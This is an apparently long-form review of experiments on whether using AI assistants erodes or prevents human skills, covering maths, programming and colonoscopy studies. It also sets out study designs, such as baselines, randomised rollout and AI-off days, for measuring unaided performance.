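|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions (305 people analysed) | Solved | 57% | 74% | −0.45 |
| | Skipped | 20% | 11% | 0.27 |
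| Fractions, with a pretest (585) | Solved | 71% | 77% | −0.20 |
| | Skipped | 10% | 7% | 0.10 (not significant) |
| Reading (168) | Solved | 76% | 89% | −0.42 |
| | Skipped | 8% | 1% | 0.42 |

The first experiment probably overstates the harm. Liu and colleagues excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the 12 practice problems, but people in the AI group could pass by copying the AI's answers. Including those who failed an attention check, they excluded 43 of 163 people from the control group and only six of 191 from the AI group. If the excluded people had been counted and had solved none of the final problems, both groups would have scored about 55%.

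The researchers acknowledge this flaw, and in the second experiment they used an unaided pretest to decide whom to exclude. Both groups then lost about 12% of their members, and the gap shrank from 17 points to six. The six-point estimate is the most trustworthy of the three, though the true gap could be between about one and 12 points.

Some of each gap comes from people giving up, because skipped problems counted as wrong. Among attempted problems, the AI group solved 71% and the control group 83% in the first experiment, 79% and 83% in the second, and 83% and 90% in the third. Skipping therefore accounts for roughly a third to a half of the difference. The remaining gap could be an underestimate, since people probably skipped the problems they were least likely to solve.

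These participants could already do basic fractions or answer a simple reading question, so the experiments come closer to testing an existing skill than experiments in which people learn a new one. But ten minutes is too short to forget how to add fractions, whereas the control group had a good opportunity to improve. Liu and colleagues chose fractions partly because people get better at them with practice, and anyone who answered wrongly saw the correct solution. In the second experiment, the control group scored one point higher on the final test than on the pretest, even though two of the three final problems took more than one step and all three pretest problems took only one. Missed practice could explain much of the six-point gap.

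The researchers also compared people by how they had used the chatbot. About 61% said they had mainly asked for answers, and they solved 65% of the final problems. Those who had asked for hints or clarification solved 76%, about the same as the control group. Because people chose how to use the AI, this comparison can't establish that hints are safe and answers are harmful. The 12% who said they had not used it at all solved 89%, far more than the control group, even though both had worked alone. They were evidently more able or more motivated, although the pretest did not detect a significant difference. Lower ability or motivation among people who asked for answers could likewise explain part of their low score.

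### When the material is new

Most other experiments of this kind have people learn something, so they bear on never-skilling more than on erosion.

The largest of these experiments took place in a Turkish high school in autumn 2023. Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024), in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, randomly gave nearly 1,000 students one of three kinds of support for mathematics practice. One group had only textbooks and notes, another had GPT Base, a chatbot much like ChatGPT, and the third had GPT Tutor, which used the same underlying model but drew on teachers' input and gave hints instead of answers. According to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*, the students came from about fifty classrooms and had four 90-minute sessions, covering about 15% of the semester's curriculum. In each session they practised and then took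 an exam without any resources.

During practice, students with GPT Base did 48% better than the control group, and students with GPT Tutor did 127% better. In the exam, the GPT Base group did 17% worse than the control group, while the GPT Tutor group did about as well as the control group. Many students copied solutions from GPT Base and did not think they had learnt less. Knowledge at Wharton's *Without Guardrails, Generative AI Can Harm Education* reports that even high-achieving students overestimated what they had learnt with AI.

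The sessions reviewed topics already taught in class, so the exam tested skills that students had partly learnt. The 17% shortfall could mean that GPT Base users missed the chance to consolidate what they knew. Without a group that did no practice, the experiment can't show whether they ended up worse than they began. The hints led to large gains during practice but no lasting benefit over a textbook.

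*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) reports the programming experiment that Lenharo describes, in which software engineers with an AI assistant scored 50% on a quiz and those without it scored 67%. The engineers completed two tasks with Trio, a Python library for running several operations at once, which none of them had used before. Everyone had up to 35 minutes, and the assistant could write complete, correct code for both tasks. They took the quiz immediately afterwards, and it covered the ideas behind the library, reading code and finding errors.

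The control group outscored the AI group by 0.74 standard deviations. With 26 people in each group, the true difference could plausibly be from about 0.2 to 1.3. The gap was largest on questions about finding errors, probably because the control group had run into more errors during the tasks and had to fix them alone. The AI group was not significantly faster overall, partly because some participants spent up to 11 minutes writing questions to the assistant.

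Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and sorted the AI users into six patterns of use. Four people who let the assistant write everything finished fastest, in an average of 19.5 minutes, and scored 39%. Four who repeatedly asked it to fix or check their code took 31 minutes and scored 24%. Seven who asked only conceptual questions took 22 minutes and scored 65%, and two who generated code and then asked about it scored 86%. These groups are tiny, and their members chose how to use the AI, as Liu's hint users did.

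In the first pilot study for this experiment, 35% of the participants who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway, and about 25% still did so after the researchers warned them, so Shen and Tamkin moved to a platform where they could record screens. Liu's participants also worked online and were told not to use other AI tools. If some of them secretly used such tools anyway, the measured gap could be too large or too small, depending on which group cheated more.

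### Experiments that found no harm, or a benefit

AI can also help people learn. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, had 211 American undergraduates spend up to 35 minutes learning about blockchain, carbon capture or gene editing and writing an essay on the topic. Half could use any AI tool, and about two-thirds of those did. On a test without AI immediately afterwards, the control group scored 56.3% and the group with access scored 6.7 percentage points higher (0.27 standard deviations). On a new test without AI a week later, the group with access was still 5.1 points ahead.

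Contractor and Reyes's results differ from Shen and Tamkin's, even though both experiments gave people an ordinary chatbot and unfamiliar material. One plausible reason is that participants had different goals. Contractor and Reyes told students to learn as they would for a college assignment, and each correct test answer earned a ticket in a lottery for $100 prizes. Shen and Tamkin told programmers to finish as fast as they could and paid a flat fee. Someone in a hurry has little reason to read the code the AI has written. The subjects also differ, since a chatbot can explain carbon capture, but people have to practise finding errors themselves.

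Contractor and Reyes compared their result with 22 estimates from 13 randomised experiments, which averaged a gain of 0.18 standard deviations. The estimate for GPT Base was a loss of 0.19. They conclude that losses often occur when AI can do the practice for the learner, and gains when it acts as a coach. Many of the positive results come from specially designed tutors, so the average does not predict the effect on someone who uses a chatbot to finish work quickly.

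The logic-puzzle experiment in *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* is harder to classify. The researchers randomly assigned 124 people to have no AI, cheap AI or expensive AI in the middle of three phases. Each request revealed one object's position and deducted a fraction of a point from the participant's score. In the final phase, without AI, the three groups did not differ significantly in accuracy (p = 0.91), but the cheap-AI group took about 112 seconds per puzzle, against 92 for people who never had AI. On a measure combining speed and accuracy, all three groups improved from the first phase to the last. The cheap-AI group improved least, by 1.32 correctly placed objects per minute against 1.95, but this difference is not significant by the usual two-sided test.

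The researchers report that people who requested AI did worse after it was removed, but this compares people who chose to ask with people who did not. Of the 82 people with access, 33 never asked. The paper's model suggests that time spent reasoning alone predicted improvement and that the number of requests did not. Random assignment supports the weaker conclusion that easy access to AI may have slowed people down later, with no sign that it made them less accurate.

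Trattner also cites an experiment by Karny and colleagues (2024) in which people made a series of decisions in a changing situation. AI improved their decisions while they had it, and the researchers detected neither a loss of skill nor lasting learning afterwards.

### Workers who already have the skill

More than half of Shen and Tamkin's programmers had at least seven years of experience, and the AI group scored lower on the quiz about a new library at every experience level. Experience apparently did not protect people from learning less with AI, though the quiz did not test anything they already knew.

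Shen and Tamkin cite research by Wiles and colleagues in which consultants without technical training did data-science tasks better with AI, but lost the advantage when they no longer had it. The consultants had no data-science skill to lose, so the AI temporarily supplied a skill rather than eroding one.

Programmers in Italy lost access to ChatGPT in spring 2023 through a temporary ban rather than an experiment. *AI and jobs* (2025), a review of research on AI and work, describes a study of the ban by Kreitmeir and Raschky, who followed 36,000 users of GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Without ChatGPT, less experienced programmers worked faster and wrote better code, while experienced ones became slightly slower at routine tasks.

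The slowdown among experienced programmers could mean they had lost some skill, but losing a tool that saved them time would explain it just as well. To tell which, researchers would need to compare the programmers' speed during the ban with their speed before ChatGPT existed. ChatGPT had been available for only about four months when the ban began, so there had been little time for skills to decay.

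The accountants in Lenharo's report fit the worry about erosion better, because they had relied on their system for more than a decade. However, nobody had randomly assigned other accountants to keep working by hand, and the Norwegian colonoscopy trial had no randomised comparison group either. None of the recent studies that Trattner reviews randomly assigned experienced professionals and then tested them on work they already knew.

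### Following users for weeks and months

The losses measured in short experiments do not simply add up over repeated sessions. If every 15-minute session with a chatbot permanently lowered a person's score by six percentage points, a daily user would go from solving 77% of fraction problems to solving none within two weeks. Most of the effect must fade between sessions or stop growing, and researchers would have to test people repeatedly to learn how much remains.

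In *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation*, participants attended three sessions over four weeks. In each, they judged alone whether four news items were real or fake, discussed the same four with a chatbot, and then judged new items alone. Their accuracy rose by about 21 percentage points while they had the chatbot. Between the first session and the last, their accuracy on the new items fell by 15.3 points. Their accuracy on the items they judged before using the chatbot that day fell by 6.8 points, which was not statistically significant.

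The researchers suggest that short-term dependency or tiredness lowered accuracy right after AI use and that people partly recovered between sessions. That would fit a habit that forms and fades quickly. But there isn't enough evidence to conclude that people recovered, because the confidence interval for the change in accuracy at the start of sessions runs from a fall of 15.3 points to a rise of 1.7, which includes a decline as large as the one after AI use.

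A more serious weakness is that every participant had the chatbot. People who judged news items alone for four weeks might have declined too, perhaps because they grew bored. The items could also explain the result, because the researchers split the 49 items among the three sessions, so each session used a different set. Nearly all the decline was in judging fabricated items, where accuracy fell by about 13 points every two weeks, while accuracy on real items barely changed. If the last set contained more convincing fakes, scores would show the same pattern without any change in skill. A comparison group judging the same items in the same weeks without the chatbot would have settled this. Only 67 of the 105 people who started remained in the analysis, and those who left may have differed from those who stayed.

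*AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck* covers a longer period, six months, but offers much weaker evidence on skill. Its three surveys at a German institute had 21, 36 and 23 respondents. Some people left and others joined between surveys, so changes in the results may reflect who answered. The surveys asked about confidence and included four mathematical problems, with accuracy ranging from 95% on the easiest to 48% on the hardest. That range reflects the problems' difficulty, and respondents could use ChatGPT to solve them, so the study did not measure unaided performance. It also had no comparison group, which the researchers acknowledge rules out conclusions about cause.

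The largest long-term study, *The Generative AI Learning Penalty* (Strömberg, Lei and Wu, 2026), followed 26,811 Chinese students in grades 7 to 12 for 30 months. Students began using AI at different times, so the study compared the change in a student's scores after starting with the change over the same months among students who had not started. Homework scores rose by 18% and homework took 30% less time, but scores on monthly closed-book exams fell by 20% within six months. Scores on the high-school and college entrance exams fell by 18% and 24%, and the full loss appeared only after about two years.

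Closed-book exams measure unaided performance, and the comparison group makes this study much stronger than the two smaller ones. But students were not randomly assigned to start using AI, so the method assumes that users' scores would otherwise have changed in step with those of the comparison students. If some students turned to AI because schoolwork had become too hard, the estimated effect of AI would include a decline that would have happened anyway. Students are also still learning new material, so lower exam scores probably reflect knowledge they never acquired more than skills they lost.

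### Lost skill or a bad surprise?

When an experiment tests people straight after removing the AI, one group has just lost a helper that answered instantly, while the other has lost little or nothing. Random assignment does not remove this difference. Some people who lost the AI may be annoyed, or decide that the remaining problems aren't worth the effort. With only three problems in the test, that reaction would look like a loss of skill.

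Liu's results give this objection some support, since part of the gap came from people skipping problems they could have attempted without penalty. The researchers suggest that once AI has done tasks in seconds, the same work feels harder to do alone. If so, people have become less willing to do the work, which is a real effect but different from becoming less able to do it. Willingness mattered a great deal because no money depended on the answers.

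Liu and colleagues describe removing the AI without warning, but the instructions told participants that ChatGPT would not be available for some problems, so they knew they would lose it but not when. In the second and third experiments, the control group also had a sidebar that disappeared before the test, containing general tips or worked solutions they had already seen. That made the change on the screen similar for both groups, but it could not make the loss equally disappointing, because a page of tips is much less useful than an AI that supplies the answers.

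In the logic-puzzle experiment, participants knew they would have AI only in the middle phase, and they earned slightly more per correct puzzle in the final phase than before. In that phase, people who had been given AI were as accurate as people who had not. This fits the idea that surprise and low stakes caused some of the harm in Liu's experiments, although the logic-puzzle experiment used a different task and much smaller groups.

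The Turkish results suggest otherwise. GPT Tutor helped students far more during practice than GPT Base did, so its users lost more when the exam began, yet they did as well as the control group. Students also practiced and then took an exam in each of four sessions, so losing the AI can hardly have surprised them after the first. The GPT Base group's poor exam results are therefore more likely to reflect what students did during practice than how they felt about losing the AI. The simpler explanation is that copying answers taught them less, though GPT Tutor may have taught its users enough to make up for any disappointment.

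Trattner separates the "tool-removal cost", the value of having a tool, from the effect of having used it. Researchers would measure this cost by randomly deciding, after practice, who may use the AI in the test. Performance should drop sharply when a useful tool is removed, even if the user has lost no skill. For example, someone who solves 77% of problems alone both before and after months of AI use, and 95% with the AI, has a tool-removal cost of 18 percentage points.

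Four changes to the usual experiment would help distinguish lost skill from a reaction to losing the AI.

| Change | If the gap comes from surprise or disappointment | If people have become less able |
|---|---|---|
| Give 20 test problems instead of three | Gap shrinks as the test goes on | Gap persists, or closes slowly with practice |
| Warn a random half just before the test | Gap is smaller in the warned half | Gap is the same in both halves |
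| Pay a random half for correct answers | Gap is smaller in the paid half | Gap is similar in both halves |
| Test again a week later, with no AI in the session | Gap has gone | Gap remains, unless the loss was brief |

People who are warned from the beginning that they will face a test alone may ask the AI for explanations instead of answers, and so learn more. An early warning is therefore useful for testing whether expecting a test protects their skills. To isolate the effect of surprise, researchers have to wait until practice is over before warning people.

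If the gap has closed by the delayed test, that rules out a lasting loss, but the cause of the original gap remains unknown. If Liu's control group did better because it had just revised fractions, that advantage would fade within a week or so, just as surprise at losing the AI would. A gap that persists is stronger evidence of a lasting loss, because annoyance at losing the AI would not last a week. Such a test is practical, since 204 of Contractor and Reyes's 211 students came back for theirs.

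The immediate test is still relevant to work. If a hospital's AI fails halfway through the morning, its doctors are in the same position as Liu's participants, and patients are affected whether the doctors have lost skill or only concentration.

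## Choosing baselines and comparison groups

The Polish and Norwegian researchers had no data on comparable doctors who worked without AI over the same months, and the researchers who tested airline pilots had no scores from before the pilots relied on automation. Both kinds of data are hard to collect afterwards. An organisation can collect both by measuring unaided performance before it introduces an AI system, and by continuing to measure some people who do not yet have it.

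### At least two measurements before the AI arrives

A single baseline shows how well people performed at one moment, but not whether they were already getting better or worse. Suppose a clinic's endoscopists have an adenoma detection rate (ADR) of 30% just before the clinic starts using AI and an unaided ADR of 28% a year later. To interpret that fall, we need to know their ADR a year before the baseline.

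| ADR a year before AI | ADR just before AI | Expected a year later, if the trend continued | Unaided ADR a year later | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32% | 30% | 28% | 28% | None |
| 30% | 30% | 30% | 28% | 2 points |
| 28% | 30% | 32% | 28% | 4 points |

Two early measurements can still mislead, because an adenoma detection rate (ADR) also varies by chance. With each rate based on 200 colonoscopies, the standard error is about three points, so every trend in the table could be noise. Three or four baselines spread over a year or more make it easier to tell a trend from chance or seasonal variation. The last baseline should come before anyone tries the AI, since habits can change within days.

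### Late baselines and moving standards

An organisation that starts measuring after the AI arrives misses any decline that has already happened. The invented endoscopist from earlier has an unaided ADR that falls slowly from 30% towards 24% through lack of practice. It is 26.2% at week 26 and 24.3% a year later, so a manager who first measures it at week 26 finds a decline of 1.9 points, a third of the true 5.7. If the cause is instead a changed habit, which lowers ADR within weeks, the manager finds no decline.

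If an organisation measures its baseline after staff have started using AI, some skill may already be gone, so a steady score from then on is no evidence that skill survived. The organisation may be able to recover an earlier baseline from old records or test results. Otherwise it can remove the AI for a while and see whether unaided performance rises, although this detects only the lost skill that people regain.

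Good early data don't help if an organisation keeps re-norming, which means resetting an average or a pass mark to fit current performance. Veeva's *Improving Colonoscopy Quality for Colorectal Cancer Screening* describes a programme for US veterans' hospitals that gives endoscopists feedback twice a year, comparing each with local and national performance. This feedback helps find doctors who do worse than their colleagues, but it can't reveal a decline they all share. If the national adenoma detection rate (ADR) falls from 50% to 46% and an average doctor's ADR falls with it, the feedback will still show that doctor as average.

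A pass mark can drift in the same way. If examiners set it each year at five points below the average, and the average falls by two points a year, the mark drops ten points in five years while about the same share of people pass. Updating the norm can also create a false decline. If AI has raised the usual adenoma detection rate from 50% to 55%, a doctor who still finds adenomas in 50% of patients on a day without AI looks five points worse than normal. Keeping everyone's original unaided scores and comparing later unaided scores with them avoids both problems.

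### Subtracting the change in the control group

Baselines show that performance changed, and a concurrent control group helps to show why. The usual method is difference-in-differences, which subtracts the control group's change from the AI group's change. Let A₁ and A₂ be the AI group's results before and after, and C₁ and C₂ the control group's. Then:

Effect of AI = (A₂ − A₁) − (C₂ − C₁)

The largest example in colonoscopy comes from the US Veterans Health Administration, which runs hospitals for military veterans. According to MedPath's *Computer Assisted Detection of Neoplasia During Colonoscopy Evaluation*, the agency bought more than 100 computer-aided detection (CADe) devices in late 2022. It could not afford enough for every medical centre, so it chose at random which centres received them. *Impact of Availability of Computer-Aided Detection Devices on Adenoma Detection During Colonoscopy*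 (Dominitz, Gawron and McKee, 2026) compared 42 facilities that received devices with 97 that did not, using more than 334,000 colonoscopies. The study gave each control facility a random "deployment date" so that its colonoscopies could also be divided into before and after.

| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 42 facilities with AI | 50.7% | 54.9% | +4.2 |
| 97 facilities without AI | 51.8% | 51.1% | −0.7 |
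| Difference | −1.1 | +3.8 | +4.9 |

The net gain in adenoma detection rate (ADR) is 4.9 percentage points. Looking only at the change within the AI facilities would give 4.2, because it leaves out the slight decline in detection at the other facilities. Comparing the two groups only afterwards would give 3.8, because the AI facilities started lower. The researchers' adjusted odds ratio of 1.22 (interval 1.15 to 1.28) is consistent with the net gain. It corresponds to a rise of about 4.9 points from 50.7%, with a range of about 3.5 to 6.1.

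The control group matters even more for doctors who started with low adenoma detection rates. GI & Hepatology News' *AI colonoscopy tool boosts adenoma detection in VA network, study finds* reports that 55% of endoscopists whose rate was below 40% before they had the AI reached 40% afterwards. But 20% of such endoscopists at control facilities also reached 40% without AI. Regression to the mean would produce some of that improvement.

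Difference-in-differences relies on the assumption that, without the AI, both groups would have changed by the same amount. Choosing the facilities at random makes this plausible. Several baselines taken before the AI is introduced help check it, because groups that were already diverging would probably have continued to diverge.

The method also shows how much a fifth Polish centre, one without AI, would have added. If its ADR had fallen by four points that winter, only two of the six points lost at the other centres would have been attributable to AI.

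### Control groups that mislead

People who choose not to use AI make a poor control group. *Implementation outcomes of AI documentation support in routine clinical practice*, a trial of AI that helps doctors write their notes, used a control group of clinicians who never turned the AI on or gave it up after briefly trying it. Such a group could be badly misleading in a study of skill erosion. Doctors who are confident in their unaided skill may be the ones who decline the AI, as most of the late-career Canadian endoscopists interviewed about CADe had done. Such doctors' skill might have held up better whether or not they used AI.

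Patients from earlier years aren't a good comparison group. HMP Global Learning Network's *AI-Assisted Colonoscopy Linked to Higher Adenoma Detection and Lower Interval CRC* describes an analysis that compared colonoscopies from 2015–2019 with those from 2022–2025, matching more than 1.5 million patients in each period on demographic and clinical characteristics. Matching makes the patients more alike, but it can't remove the effects of anything that changed for every doctor between the two periods, such as better cameras or new training.

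A hospital can sometimes find a control group in its own organisation. Ladabaum, Shepard and colleagues (2023), in *Computer-aided Detection of Polyps Does Not Improve Colonoscopist Performance*, report the three-month Stanford trial, in which ADR was slightly lower with CADe than before it. They installed the devices in one outpatient unit and used the health system's five other units as controls. For each endoscopist, they went back through the records until they had as many earlier colonoscopies as that person had done during the trial, so that each doctor carried the same weight in both periods. After accounting for the control units and the patients' characteristics, the difference-in-differences odds ratio was 1.14 in favour of AI, with an interval from 0.83 to 1.56, even though ADR had fallen in the unit with AI. The estimate is too imprecise to show an effect in either direction.

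Stanford returned the devices after three months. The published comparison covers the periods before and during AI use, but colonoscopies from the months after the return would have provided a withdrawal phase with a concurrent control group at almost no extra cost.

### Having AI available is not the same as using it

Dominitz and colleagues measured the effect of having AI available. They had no record of whether the endoscopist used AI in each colonoscopy, so the 54.9% mixes assisted and unaided work. In a survey of 124 of the endoscopists, about three-quarters said they used AI in more than 80% of screening and surveillance colonoscopies.

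Without records of which colonoscopies used AI, the overall adenoma detection rate (ADR) can't show whether unaided skill has changed. Suppose endoscopists used AI in 85% of colonoscopies. An ADR of 55.6% with AI and 50.9% without it would average 54.9%, and so would 56.0% with AI and 48.7% without it. Unaided detection would have stayed level in the first case and dropped by about two points in the second. Dominitz and colleagues describe the effect on endoscopists' skill as undetermined.

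Measuring unaided skill requires records of AI use, but someone other than the doctor also has to decide when the AI is off. At Stanford, technicians noted whether each endoscopist had the AI on, and it was on in 1,008 of 1,037 eligible colonoscopies. The endoscopists had chosen which 29 to do without it, and 29 is far too few to estimate an adenoma detection rate.

The veterans' agency then used the results to justify buying devices for all its facilities, as Dominitz told GI & Hepatology News. This was reasonable for patients, but it eliminated the comparison group. According to a summary of a talk by Dominitz, the agency has also built a record of CADe use into its reporting software. It still has the earlier ADRs of more than 800 endoscopists, and the first 42 facilities have used AI for longer than the rest. If every facility had days without AI, the agency could test whether unaided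 detection is lower where doctors have had AI longest. But it could no longer detect a loss that sets in within weeks and then stops growing, because that loss would already have affected doctors at every facility.

### Starting and stopping AI at random times

Many trials randomise, case by case, whether a person sees the AI's advice. This is a poor way to look for skill loss because the trial has no comparison group that has never used the AI. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that colonoscopy trials have this weakness. Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, reviewed 274 randomised trials of algorithms that assist people and found that only 51 dealt with how behaviour changes with repeated use.

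Wang and Baiocchi propose randomising people to different schedules instead. In an ordinary stepped-wedge trial, every group eventually receives the AI, at different, randomly chosen times. Their "stepped double wedge" adds groups that begin with AI and lose it at different times, and groups that always or never have it. The simplest version has two periods. The shares below come from their formula for minimising the worst-case error, and the ADRs are invented.

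| Group | Period 1 | Period 2 | Share of participants | ADR in period 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | No AI | No AI | 31% | 50% |
| Starting | No AI | AI | 25% | 56% |
| Always | AI | AI | 25% | 54% |
| Stopping | AI | No AI | 18% | 46% |

Four comparisons follow from the results in period 2. Wang and Baiocchi call them the global, immediate, habituation and skilling effects:

- Global (always − never): 54 − 50 = +4 points. Patients benefit from AI in steady use.
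- Immediate (starting − never): 56 − 50 = +6 points. The benefit is larger when AI is new.
- Habituation (always − starting): 54 − 56 = −2 points. Some of the benefit wears off, perhaps through automation bias.
- Skilling (stopping − never): 46 − 50 = −4 points. People who lose the AI do worse than people who never had it.

A hospital that compared only the "always" and "never" groups would find a four-point gain and miss the equally large loss in unaided performance.

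The skilling effect can be calculated without baseline measurements, but it then can't separate lost skill from missed improvement. Suppose both groups had an adenoma detection rate of 48% before the trial. That would mean the "stopping" group lost two points and the "never" group gained two that the AI users missed. Only two points of the four-point gap would be skill erosion.

Wang and Baiocchi assume that the AI stays the same throughout the trial and that participants don't influence each other. Updates to a chatbot would break the first assumption, and colleagues discussing the AI would break the second. They suggest randomising whole sites where participants are likely to influence each other. Their design also spreads participants over many groups, so it needs more people than a simple comparison of always using AI with never using it.

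### Routine results or a fixed test

Routine outcomes such as ADR are easy to collect and come from the patients doctors actually treat. But they depend on case mix and, once AI is in use, on which cases doctors still handle without it. *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* argues that doctors probably get more AI support on harder cases, so a correlation between heavier support and poorer later results doesn't show that the support caused them.

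The same tendency can hide a decline. Suppose half of a radiologist's cases are hard, and that the radiologist alone is right on 60% of the hard ones and 90% of the easy ones, or 75% overall. The radiologist then starts using AI for 80% of the hard cases and 20% of the easy ones. Four in five of the remaining cases are easy, so unaided accuracy rises to 84% with no change in skill. If the radiologist had become five points worse on both kinds of case, recorded unaided accuracy would still rise, from 75% to 79%.

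Skill can be measured with a fixed test set, a collection of recorded cases, such as mammograms or colonoscopy videos, whose correct answers experts have already established. Gan and Gan (2026), in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, recommend testing people on cases they have not seen before, with and without the AI. Where real errors are too rare, testers can plant known errors in work they have otherwise checked. Software engineers and trainers of nuclear reactor operators already use versions of this method.

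A test set also makes it possible to count false alarms, which ADR ignores. Gan and Gan use a standard index called d′ ("d-prime"):

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

The sensitivity score d′ is z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate). The hit rate is the share of errors a person catches, the false-alarm rate is the share of sound cases they wrongly flag, and z converts a percentage into a position on the normal curve. Someone who catches 50% of errors and wrongly flags 5% of sound cases scores 0 − (−1.64) = 1.64. Someone who catches 79% and wrongly flags 20% also scores 0.80 − (−0.84) = 1.64. A person's hit rate can therefore rise from 50% to 79%, or fall back, just because they have become more or less willing to flag cases.

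Test sets also have weaknesses. Watching a recorded colonoscopy tests whether a doctor recognises a polyp on the screen, but not whether the doctor would have opened the fold of bowel that hid it. People may concentrate harder in a test than during a busy workday, and disease is usually far more common in a test than in ordinary work. Gan and Gan add that the test cases should resemble those people would face if the AI failed. If it fails because the work has changed, those cases will be unfamiliar.

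Test scores and the adenoma detection rate on AI-off days are most useful together. If the detection rate falls but test scores hold steady, the likely explanations are different patients, a heavier workload or less careful inspection. If both fall and the control group's do not, lost skill is much more likely.

### Repeated tests and people who leave

People get better at tests by taking them, even without AI, as the puzzle solvers in *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* did. This practice effect can hide a loss of skill. If practice adds five points and AI use takes away three, the AI users' scores still rise by two. Researchers can see the loss only by comparing them with a control group that takes the same tests on the same dates without AI and gains five points.

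Repeating identical cases makes the problem worse, because people remember them. But if the cases are new each time, the later ones may be harder, which could explain the falling scores in *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation*. Trattner recommends rotating matched sets. With three sets, a third of the participants take them in the order A, B, C, a third in the order B, C, A and a third in the order C, A, B. A hard set B then lowers the average equally at every stage.

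The order of assisted and unaided work matters too. In a study that Trattner describes, people checked health claims with AI four times and then without it four times. In one group, accuracy was 88.6% with AI and 69.2% without it. Because the unaided claims always came last, tiredness could have widened the gap or practice could have narrowed it. Randomising the order would have prevented these effects from skewing the comparison.

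Tests may preserve the skill they measure, since each one is a session of unaided practice. Trattner suggests having a random subset of participants skip the intermediate tests. If they do worse at the end than those who took every test, testing has helped preserve the others' skill.

People also drop out of studies, seldom at random. Suppose 100 doctors have an average baseline ADR of 30%, and the 20 who leave before the next measurement averaged 22%. The 80 who stay had an average baseline of 32%, so the group's ADR appears to rise by two percentage points even though nobody has changed. Comparing each person with their own baseline removes this error, but the people who left may still have been the ones losing skill. In Trattner's example, 474 of 552 participants returned for the delayed test. If they scored 70% and the missing 14% would have scored 50%, the true average would be about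 67%. Researchers should therefore report how many people left each group and their baseline scores, and calculate how bad the missing results would have to be to change the conclusion.

### A recommended design

The following design combines these safeguards and suits any organisation with several sites, such as a hospital group or a software company. The time periods are examples.

1. Take baselines early. Give everyone an unaided test at least twice, and preferably three times, in the six months before the first site gets AI. Collect routine results for a year or more before that.
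2. Introduce the AI to sites in random order. The veterans' agency showed that this can be practical, because few organisations can equip every site at once.
3. Switch the AI off on randomly chosen days. The Polish centres' equipment did so automatically by date. Random dates are better than a fixed weekday, which might attract particular doctors or patients.
4. Withdraw the AI from one group for a few months, and test its members again at the end.
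5. Keep a small group without AI until the study ends.

| Group of sites | Months 1–6 | Months 7–12 | Months 13–18 | Months 19–24 | Months 25–27 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | No AI | AI | AI | AI | AI withdrawn |
| B | No AI | No AI | AI | AI | AI |
| C | No AI | No AI | No AI | AI | AI |
| D | No AI | No AI | No AI | No AI | No AI |

After the baselines, everyone takes an unaided test every six months and again in month 27. In month 24, group A's members are still using AI on most days, so their scores reflect any change in habits. By month 27 they have worked without AI for three months. If their scores rise more than group D's between the two tests, the difference is the part of the lost skill that returns without teaching.

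Groups B and C serve as controls for group A until they get AI themselves, and they show whether a loss of skill depends on how long people have had AI. Gan and Gan, who propose a similar staggered introduction for teams that check work, point out that the analysis must allow for the calendar date. More sites have AI as the study goes on, so anything else that changes over the same months could look like an effect of AI. Gan and Gan also suggest randomly assigning some teams to extra training, to test whether it can replace the practice that AI takes away.

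Group D is the hardest to justify. If AI raises the ADR by five points, about 50 more patients in every 1,000 leave group D's clinics with no adenoma found, although most of the extra adenomas that AI finds are tiny. But without group D, the study has no unexposed people once group C starts, and a change that affects every site in the last year could be mistaken for skill erosion. A compromise is to keep the group small, set an end date and have a human colleague double-check the work where the task allows it. Showing group D the AI's marks after they finish their own search would spoil the comparison, because people may search differently when they expect the marks. In Du-Crow and colleagues' mammography experiment, people searched less of the image when they knew the marks were coming.

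A single clinic can't run all of this, but it can take several baseline measurements, schedule AI-off days at random and use the same test set as a neighbouring clinic that doesn't have AI yet.

Each comparison in the design answers a different question.

| Comparison | Question it answers | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|
| Change in all work at AI sites, minus change at control sites | Does having AI available improve results? | Whether unaided skill has changed |
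| AI days against AI-off days in the same months | How much does AI add for these people now? | Whether they were better before AI |
| AI-off days against the same people's baseline | Has unaided performance changed? | Whether AI was the cause |
| That change, minus the control group's change | Did AI use cause the change? | Whether it is lasting |
| Group A in month 27 against month 24, minus the change in group D | How much returns once AI use stops? | How much retraining would restore |
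| Group A against group C in month 24 | Does a loss grow with longer use? | A loss that is complete within weeks |
| AI-trained newcomers against earlier newcomers at the same stage | Did newcomers acquire the skill? | Whether AI or another change in training was the cause |

### People who trained with AI from the start

Newcomers who have always worked with AI have no pre-AI baseline, so yearly tests can show whether they are improving but not whether they would have learnt more without AI. An editorial on the veterans' study, which Calafiore summarises, warns that trainees may come to depend on AI, and that this could hide a lack of skill until they have to work without it.

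The most direct comparison is with people who trained before AI arrived and took the same test at the same stage. Stage is better defined by experience, such as the 200th colonoscopy, than by years of training, because AI may change how many cases a trainee handles in a year. The organisation must keep the test cases confidential so that later trainees can't study them. It must also report actual scores, because ranking trainees only within their own cohort would hide a decline shared by the whole cohort.

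Experienced colleagues are not a substitute for the earlier cohort, because they have had many more years of practice and may have lost some skill to AI themselves. This is another reason to begin testing before AI arrives, since nobody can now test last decade's trainees at the stage they had reached then.

Cohorts also differ for reasons unrelated to AI, such as admission standards or teaching. *Beyond Time Saved*, a paper on AI that writes clinical notes, therefore proposes comparing trainees in programmes that have just adopted AI with trainees in matched programmes that delay it. Trainees would take a test on entry, work on standardised cases and take periodic tests with the AI off. The entry test shows whether the two groups started out alike, though it isn't a baseline for a skill they have yet to learn.

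Difference-in-differences also works here with cohorts instead of repeated measurements. Suppose that in programmes that adopted AI, trainees averaged 72% on the final test in the last cohort before adoption and 64% in the first cohort to train with it. In programmes that waited, the corresponding cohorts averaged 71% and 69%. Scores fell by eight points in the AI programmes and two in the others, so training with AI accounts for about six points of the drop, provided that scores in both groups would otherwise have changed by the same amount.

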